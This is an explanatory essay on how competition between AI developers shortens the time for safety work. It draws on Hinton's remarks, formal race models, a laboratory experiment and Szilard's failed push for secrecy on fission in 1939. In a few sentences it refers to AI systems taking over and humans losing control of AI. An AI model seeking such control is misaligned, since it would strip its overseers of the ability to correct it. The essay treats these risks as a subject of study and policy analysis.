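# How AI races shorten the time for safety work, and why researchers thought about security late

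## What the two worries are and how they connect

On December 7, 2024, three days before he received the Nobel Prize in Physics, Geoffrey Hinton told reporters in Stockholm that superintelligence was coming faster than he had thought, and added, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier." Hinton is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto whose research since the 1980s laid foundations for modern artificial intelligence (AI). Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the smartest humans, and Hinton thought it could arrive in five to twenty years, according to CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024).

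That remark raises two worries. Competition between companies or states may bring a dangerous technology sooner, and the people who build it may start working on its dangers late. Nuclear physicists, molecular biologists and the engineers of the internet all faced some version of these problems. Within AI, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has described a change of mind similar to Hinton's.

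Hinton said he felt no guilty regret, which he defined as what a person feels after doing something while knowing it was wrong. In the same circumstances, he said, he would do the same again. A year later, in an interview reported by Sun (2025) in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, he contrasted this with a milder regret at how things had turned out. AI was coming faster than expected, and there might not be enough time to work out how people could coexist with it. In November 2026, TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reported that he had gone further and wondered whether the whole technology was a mistake, though this was still a judgment made in hindsight rather than an admission of guilt.

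The distinction is only partly valid. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded the day before the press conference, Hinton explained that he started late because he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off "and we could worry about it later." He misjudged the timing, but he also recalled that Alan Turing, the British mathematician, had implied in the early 1950s that machines smarter than people would be the end of us, so the idea had been available for decades. Hinton said most people don't think about that problem until it gets close.

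### Safety, security and misuse

Hinton's word was "safety," which in its narrow sense means preventing harm that nobody intends. Security means preventing deliberate harm, such as theft, attack or sabotage. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the computation and compares the results. But the checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an eavesdropper who alters the message and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

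A system can have one kind of protection without the other. For example, a self-driving car may drive safely but still be open to hackers, and a medical AI system may keep its data from thieves but still give biased results.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. Preventing it is a security problem because somebody intends the harm, but protecting the system from break-ins is not enough. A criminal who asks a chatbot to write fraudulent emails may be a paying customer who hasn't broken into anything.

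Official documents often define safety and security differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, counts protection from malicious use as part of safety and uses "security" only for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. In Stockholm, Hinton probably had the narrow meaning in mind. In his interview the day before, he had separated near-term dangers, mostly people misusing AI while still in charge of it, from the longer-term danger of AI systems taking over. He wished he had worried about the takeover sooner.

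A field can therefore start to address accidents before it addresses attackers, or the reverse. The internet's engineers, for example, added much of its security after settling its design. To find out when researchers began to take their field's dangers seriously, one has to consider accidents and attackers separately.

### Arms races and dual-use technology

The classic definition of an arms race comes from *Arms Races* (1958) by the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington, who described it as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, resulting from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears." Each side's build-up must depend on the other's. Huntington therefore did not count the United States' naval expansion in the 1880s and 1890s as a race, because the country apparently enlarged its navy without regard to what any other power was doing.

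*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) later applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's test for an arms race, which looks for military spending that grows by more than 10 percent a year when 4 or 5 percent is normal. Military AI did not come close to meeting it, with an outside estimate putting American defense spending on AI research at about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of the defense budget. That figure is now old. The article's other argument holds up better. It says that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so nobody can count it the way navies count battleships.

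The spending threshold matters less for the time left to work on safety than the reaction Huntington described, in which rivals speed up or build up because each fears the other will get ahead. Companies can react this way as well as states, and people now loosely call both cases an arms race. Hinton, for example, used the phrase in Stockholm for the countries that make autonomous weapons, and in the interview that TechRadar reported he complained of AI companies racing to stay ahead of one another.

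Knowledge or tools are dual-use if they serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Medical research, for instance, may also help people make biological weapons. Dual use makes races harder to avoid in two ways. The peaceful benefits give everyone a respectable reason to continue. Outsiders also cannot easily tell a rival's civilian program from a military one, so a nervous government may start racing against a weapons program that does not exist.

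### How a race and a late start combine

The time for safety work runs from the start of serious work on a danger to the arrival of the technology that poses it:

time for safety work = arrival date − date when serious work starts

A race moves the arrival date forward. Late attention moves the starting date back. (A warning is not a start: Turing's remark set nobody to work on controlling superintelligent machines.)

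To illustrate the effect, suppose that a technology would arrive in year 10 without a race, and that making it safe takes ten years of work. Researchers may start at once or five years late, and a race may bring the arrival forward by four years.

| Invented example | Work starts | Technology arrives | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt start, no race | Year 0 | Year 10 | 10 years |
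| Late start, no race | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years |
| Prompt start, race | Year 0 | Year 6 | 6 years |
| Late start, race | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year |

A race or a late start alone leaves at least half of the time needed, but together they leave only a tenth. The race takes away four years in both cases, which is 40 percent of a prompt starter's time and 80 percent of a late starter's. With both, the late starter would have to work ten times as fast to finish. More people would help, and there is room to add them. In April 2026, Hinton guessed that "maybe one percent" of the work on AI goes into making it safer, according to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026). But ten times as many people can't finish in a tenth of the time if one experiment has to wait for the results of another.

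Nobody can know in advance when AI will become smarter than people, and informed guesses differ widely. In November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), Hinton was telling audiences that it might happen within ten years, while Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke of possibly 18 months. A team that planned ten years of work would be less than a sixth of the way through if the shorter estimate proved right.

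A technology can arrive "faster than I thought" because competition sped it up or because the forecast was wrong from the beginning. The NZ Herald, covering the same press conference, connected Hinton's remark with his fears about AI and arms, but his own explanation the day before suggests the forecast was wrong. The two causes can also combine, because researchers who overlook the competition will expect the technology too late and so put off work on its dangers.

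Finally, haste can reduce how much safety work gets done in the time available. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard, which caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case is evidence about haste in general, and racing is one cause of haste.

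### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why working earlier is not an obvious remedy. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his best-known wording: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." To keep a technology from doing harm, people have to know that it will do harm and be able to change it, but these conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its effects to justify changing it. Later the harms are plain, but control has become expensive and slow.

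According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge thought technologies were hard to change when they had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power and the American space shuttle, among other cases. AI now fits much of this description, with developers committing hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers. Collingridge also saw competition as a separate obstacle, because firms or states that compete to perfect one version of a technology stop exploring the alternatives, and influential people become less able to criticize it.

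The years in the example above are therefore useful for different things. Researchers who start late miss the period when the design would have been easy to change. A race shortens the period just before arrival, when nearly finished systems exist and their faults are easiest to study. If both happen, researchers may get only one year, when the design is already hard to change and the evidence has only begun to come in.

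Since people will make mistakes about new technologies, Collingridge wanted them to retain some control by favoring decisions they could reverse quickly and at low cost, and by keeping several technical options open. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for today's policymakers, which they call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

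### Two objections

One objection to starting early is that work on an unknown technology may be wasted. Hinton's Nobel Prize, for example, was partly for the Boltzmann machine, a network from the 1980s that learns from examples, and researchers no longer use such machines as he did then. If he had spent those years making Boltzmann machines safe, much of that work might not have applied to the chatbots of the 2020s. Rules can become outdated just as quickly. Some governments tied their requirements to the amount of computing power used to train a model, and developers then found ways to improve models by using more computing power after training, when the model is answering questions.

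Not all early work is so tied to one design, though. Turing's contemporaries could have studied whether less intelligent beings can keep control of more intelligent ones without knowing about chatbots. Genus and Stirling make a related point on Collingridge's behalf: past decisions about similar technologies can teach people to avoid big mistakes even when they know little about the new one. And a lot of early work has to be wasted before the advantage of starting early disappears. In the invented example, suppose that half of the work done in the first five years proves useless. In a race, a prompt starter still has three and a half years of useful work when the technology arrives, while a late starter has one. The dispute is over how much early work carries over, which probably varies by technology.

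The other worry is that going slower may only hand the lead to a rival. NIPP (2021), a hawkish American defense think tank, gives a Cold War version of this worry. Supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses had argued that if the United States showed restraint, the Soviets would stop deploying new missiles. NIPP says that American inaction has not led opponents to hold back and has sometimes encouraged them. American officials now reason similarly about China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans subject to Chinese-controlled AI. It also cites Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems whose aims do not quite match those of their makers.

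Arbel and Tokson reply that this race has no finish line and that leads erode as knowledge spreads. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. But the spread of knowledge is not enough to justify restraint. If a rival is four months behind and keeps its pace, a pause by the leader delays the technology by at most four months. The delay is longer only if the rival depended on copying the leader or agrees to slow down too.

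Hinton applied the same reasoning to himself in 2025, when he told an interviewer that AI might have come "a week or two" later without him. If he is right, staying out of the field would have barely delayed AI, but he could have done a good deal more to make safety work start earlier. Holding back may have a different effect for a government or a leading company, because its rivals watch what it does and adjust. The effect also depends on whether those rivals are racing at all, which the government or company often does not know.

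## Why a race can reduce safety: formal models and a laboratory experiment

Developers in a race may take fewer precautions than they know how to take. A team that skips a precaution gets ahead, which gives rivals a reason to skip it too, and other people bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. Economists and philosophers have modeled this argument mathematically, and in 2024 and 2025 two researchers tested a version of it on paid volunteers. The models show which assumptions the argument needs, and some models reach opposite conclusions, but none of this work measures what AI companies do.

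### Two teams and a known lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

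Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes the disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses s, the follower can finish first only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Its payoff is then just under s − d, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, or s(1 − e) on average. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

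s − d ≤ s(1 − e)

The right-hand side equals s − se, so the condition reduces to se ≤ d, or s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it undercuts | Follower's payoff if it lets the leader win |
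|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The follower never overtakes the leader. The leader drops precautions only because the follower would otherwise drop even more of its own, and how many the leader has to drop depends on how much the follower hates losing.

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all possible leads, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead and average safety are both one third, and the chance of disaster is two thirds. This matches their general formula for this case, 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), where n is the number of teams.

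### More rivals and more information

The maximum μ shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If it is large, teams differ so much in skill that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. Setting μ = 2 and e = 1 in the paper's formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
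| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger mainly because they shrink the best team's lead over the next, which averages two thirds with two teams and one third with five. The one exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Adding teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

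More surprisingly, a race can become less safe when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows nothing about its position gains from skipping a precaution only if the race is very close, but it bears the added risk in every race it wins. When capabilities are public, teams in close races know the race is close and cut safety heavily. Teams with huge leads can't offset this, because the most they can do is make their own work completely safe.

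If this result held generally, publishing measurements of AI capabilities would be dangerous. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In real research, luck matters too. When a small lead only improves a team's odds, publicity also has a useful effect, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. A later version, Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also concludes that public information is less risky than private information unless small leads decide the race.

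The result about the number of developers is also open to dispute. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which every developer ends up with a product and the least cautious one determines the danger for everyone. A single developer would be fairly careful. If developers care much less about winning than about avoiding catastrophe, the race is most dangerous with two of them and becomes safer as more join, because a small relaxation of restrictions is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded field. The benefit of such a relaxation is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five.

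If a government pushed five companies to merge into two, the danger would therefore fall in most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues considered but rise in Polborn's model. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's recklessness can cause a disaster, while Polborn assumes that any competitor's can. Polborn's assumption seems closer to an industry in which several companies run powerful systems at the same time.

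### Models from 2026

Companies can respond to one another, unlike teams that choose their safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves, meaning they advance no faster than safety research.

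A firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective rate of disaster is below that figure, firms do better by racing, so pacing can't last. When it is above (1 − g)α, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing can't last. Between the two figures, firms may settle into racing or into pacing.

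For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the two figures are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case in which the effective rate was 0.9 and one firm had a small lead. The leader earned 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, and 0.3448 if it raced at once. This 1.5 percent difference is enough to keep the leader racing, even though both firms would do better by pacing together.

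So the more dangerous the technology is to the firms themselves, the easier it is for them to hold back without a government's help. But they count only their own lost profits, so they could still accept a risk that is far too large for everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that keep new models to themselves for a while before releasing them. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly speeds up gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival notices. At moderate risk, firms keep pacing themselves only if the delay is short enough. Openness makes the race safer in this model because it lets firms detect and respond to a rival that stops pacing itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams learn only whether they are in a close race.

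*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Dividing the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. In a large enough market, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a 2026 article by UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

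Their model also complicates proposals to ration computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also allow more safety work. More competitors make things worse in this model, whereas they made things better in the 2025 model that Polborn also co-wrote. In the new model, safety uses up part of each firm's resources, while in the earlier one a firm that held back gave up only its chance of winning.

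Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much each of three motives speeds up AI development. A company may hurry because it prefers profits sooner, because it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates, or because it wants to beat its rivals to a commercial prize. In Gan's calibration, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months, giving people 51 more months to work on safety, and would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 percent.

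Gan attributes most of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule to the contest for the prize. Removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of that gap. The contest accounts for less if shared risk is removed first, and its average share across the two orders is 65 percent. That average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

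These percentages are less informative than they look. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research. At that speed, each month saved adds about 8.3 percent to the cumulative risk. Impatience and shared risk explain a willingness to accept only 0.75 percent, and Gan set the strength of the contest to account for the rest. The effect of any motive left out of the model is therefore counted as rivalry. The model leaves out customers, for instance, so a company loses no sales when it moves computing power from serving them to research.

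The models also address whether one firm's restraint only hands the lead to a rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too. Gan finds that they slow down only partly, so one firm's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every firm.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The players competed in anonymous pairs, each in the role of a company seeking "technological supremacy." In every round both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points according to both choices:

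| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

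In the 90 percent version, each player has an incentive to choose Unsafe, even though both do better if they always choose Safe. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect only 6.8. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points.

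Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 90 percent and 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. Taste for risk had no detectable effect.

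At 10 percent risk, the share of Unsafe choices was 64 percent, about a third of a standard deviation higher than in the other groups. This comparison is weak because the researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group facing 60 percent risk. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

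The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high. However, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others.

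The experiment suggests that people copy a rival's recklessness, but it gives only weak support to the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes them reckless. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This result was barely significant when the analysis took account of players' first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it left them out (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

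The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people less safe, because every player had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. The setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in most of the formal models a disaster hurts everyone. Players might be more careful if their risks could hurt others too, or less careful if others shared the harm.

### When safety pays

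A company's managers have far more at stake than £2, and they answer to investors, regulators and staff. Records of how long companies test their models before release are better evidence of how managers behave than any game. Expert opinion does support the general worry about races. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, and competition among developers or states tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave competition a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. When they assumed practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10 percent, but competition was not one of them.

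One reason for hope is that safety may bring rewards that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out. Suppose that a winner who causes a disaster must also pay a penalty L, measured on the same scale as the value of success. A follower that undercuts the leader now expects (s − d) − L(1 − s + d), and the leader can afford

s = (d + L(1 + d)) / (e + L)

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, a penalty of 0.25 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 0.7. Liability protects the careful leader by making it less attractive for the follower to cut corners.

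Customers can have a similar effect. If their preference for reliable products offsets half of the disadvantage that precautions create in the race, the leader's advantage has twice the effect on its safety, which again rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If it offsets the whole disadvantage, companies have no reason to cut corners. A good reputation has the same effect when it brings in business.

These rewards are most plausible for harms that customers notice and courts can trace to a company, such as a chatbot that leaks private data. They are much weaker for the disasters that worry Hinton. Customers can't easily tell which company is more likely to lose control of a future system, and no company can pay damages larger than its assets. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) considered liability and other ways of steering developers between two technologies with uncertain harms,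 and found that the best approach depends heavily on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits.

Companies could also agree to restrain themselves. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, and looked for conditions that make cooperation more likely. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible bargain between states, in which the lagging state gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the 2013 model's terms, such a bargain lowers enmity, because the follower benefits from the leader's success.

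Governments can impose similar terms on companies within their own borders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this is harder between countries. Officials who fear falling behind a rival might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI.

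## Physicists' attempt to keep nuclear fission secret, 1933–1940

Between 1933 and 1940 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep dangerous discoveries in nuclear physics secret. He started about twelve years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb, so his case is a test of how much an early warning can achieve. He worried about security rather than safety, because he feared that a hostile government might use such a bomb deliberately.

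An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction. When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. *Nuclear fission* (2026) explains that the reaction can sustain itself only if each fission releases more than one neutron on average. If every fission caused two more, about 80 doublings would split all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium.

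In practice, each fission must release well over one neutron to sustain a chain reaction, because some neutrons escape and some nuclei absorb neutrons without splitting. If each fission releases two, the reaction can continue as long as no more than half are lost. The number released per fission therefore determines whether a chain reaction is possible, and in 1939 Szilard badly wanted to keep that number secret.

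### An idea without a mechanism

In 1933, just after fleeing Germany for England, Szilard wondered whether some element might give off two neutrons when struck by one. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning that it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected most people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action."

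Britain's leading physicists disliked secrecy on principle, and they suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for the money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. His patent assumed a kind of nuclear reaction that nobody had observed. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thought Szilard's colleagues had good reason to treat him as something of a crank (Grace, 2014, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

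Szilard eventually gave up too. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled writing to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. He dated the letter December 21, 1938, the month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that neutrons split uranium. When the news reached him in January, he telegraphed to cancel the withdrawal.

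Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, so he saw at once what fission might lead to, but this gave him only a short lead. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had also thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934. After the news of fission spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each had the idea independently within about a week. Szilard spent much of that time in bed with a cold. By then his main advantage was that he already had a plan for secrecy.

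British indifference may have been lucky. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad that he had not started his search for the chain reaction in Britain, because Germany might then have got the bomb first. Starting early on a danger gives people more time only if it doesn't also speed up the technology, and Szilard had wanted money to look for the reaction itself.

### Two ways of being cautious

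Fermi, who had fled Fascist Italy, was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard was now looking for allies. Szilard asked another Columbia physicist, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that work on fission should stay secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, which he put at 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it."

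Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction because it was unproven, while to Szilard it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. They disagreed about what to do while the answer was unknown, so more data on neutrons could not settle the matter. Fermi's habit protects scientists from raising false alarms, and it works well when mistakes do little harm. In this case, delaying publication by a few months would have lost some physicists credit, while publishing too soon might have helped Hitler get a bomb.

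On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris that fission might release neutrons, that this might make extremely dangerous bombs possible, and that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing. But he presented the letter as only a precaution, to explain a cable he might send later. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski recalled that the group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and they "simply published."

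Their note in *Nature* in mid-March reported that fission does release neutrons. Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia on March 3, using a gram of radium he rented with $2,000 borrowed from a friend. Fermi's group confirmed it with a different experiment. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia.

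Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was a basic duty of science, but he accepted that the majority was against him and agreed to ask for a delay. When he learned of the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the number of neutrons was still unpublished and that Joliot would stop publishing too if Columbia stayed silent. If Joliot continued, he argued, Columbia would know Joliot's results but Joliot wouldn't know Columbia's. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department.

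### The French refusal

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, drafted a telegram to Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban, whom Weisskopf knew well. It was sent on March 31. They proposed that physicists submit papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing until it was certain publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

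The plan quickly gained support. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy was possible or that fission could cause a devastating explosion, but he went along. The French were the only ones who had not joined.

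Weart found several reasons for the French team's refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially when the only backers they knew of were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. If someone else published first, the French might lose credit for the discovery and then the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought industrial power was much closer than a bomb, which physicists still thought would need many tons of natural uranium. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of German and Soviet hands, or that scientists in those countries had overlooked chain reactions.

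A press error added to these doubts. The Carnegie group had seen neutrons that come out seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. An American news service wrongly reported that the French had merely confirmed this result, so the secret seemed to be leaking in America already. The French cabled around April 5 that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard explained the difference between the two kinds of neutrons and asked again, and Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now."

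The French also mistakenly believed that scientists everywhere were hard at work on fission neutrons, as Fermi's letter had suggested. Weart found that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, so an agreement between New York and Paris might have kept the number secret for some time. Joliot wrote to Szilard on April 19 that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to include every laboratory likely to take up the question.

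Pegram also decided in favor of publishing, partly because of a misunderstanding. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about Columbia's results and sworn him to secrecy. When Rabi discovered that Goldhaber knew the results, he took this as proof that they had leaked.

On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The next day Szilard, in a *Memorandum* (1939), called it almost certain that the number was about two. The true value lies between these estimates, and the difference affects how easy a chain reaction looks:

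| Estimate | Neutrons per fission | Share that can go to waste |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 2 | 50% |
| True value | 2.5 | 60% |
| Paris (middle of the range) | 3.5 | 71% |

The French paper made a chain reaction seem easier than it was, and it persuaded many physicists that one was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and start experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to April 29, one week after the paper appeared. Soviet physicists may have approached their Academy of Sciences for the same reason. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

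### What the physicists withheld in 1940

In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not come up yet, and that physicists might still set up "a sort of second line of defense." After war broke out in September, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but physicists in the neutral United States kept publishing. According to the National Academies' *Frank Baldwin Jewett*, almost a hundred articles on fission had appeared by the time American scientists were pressing their government about the subject.

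Szilard hoped that the new federal committee on uranium would impose secrecy, and he suggested paying young physicists who gave up the chance to make their names by publishing. The committee did nothing, and at its April 1940 meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

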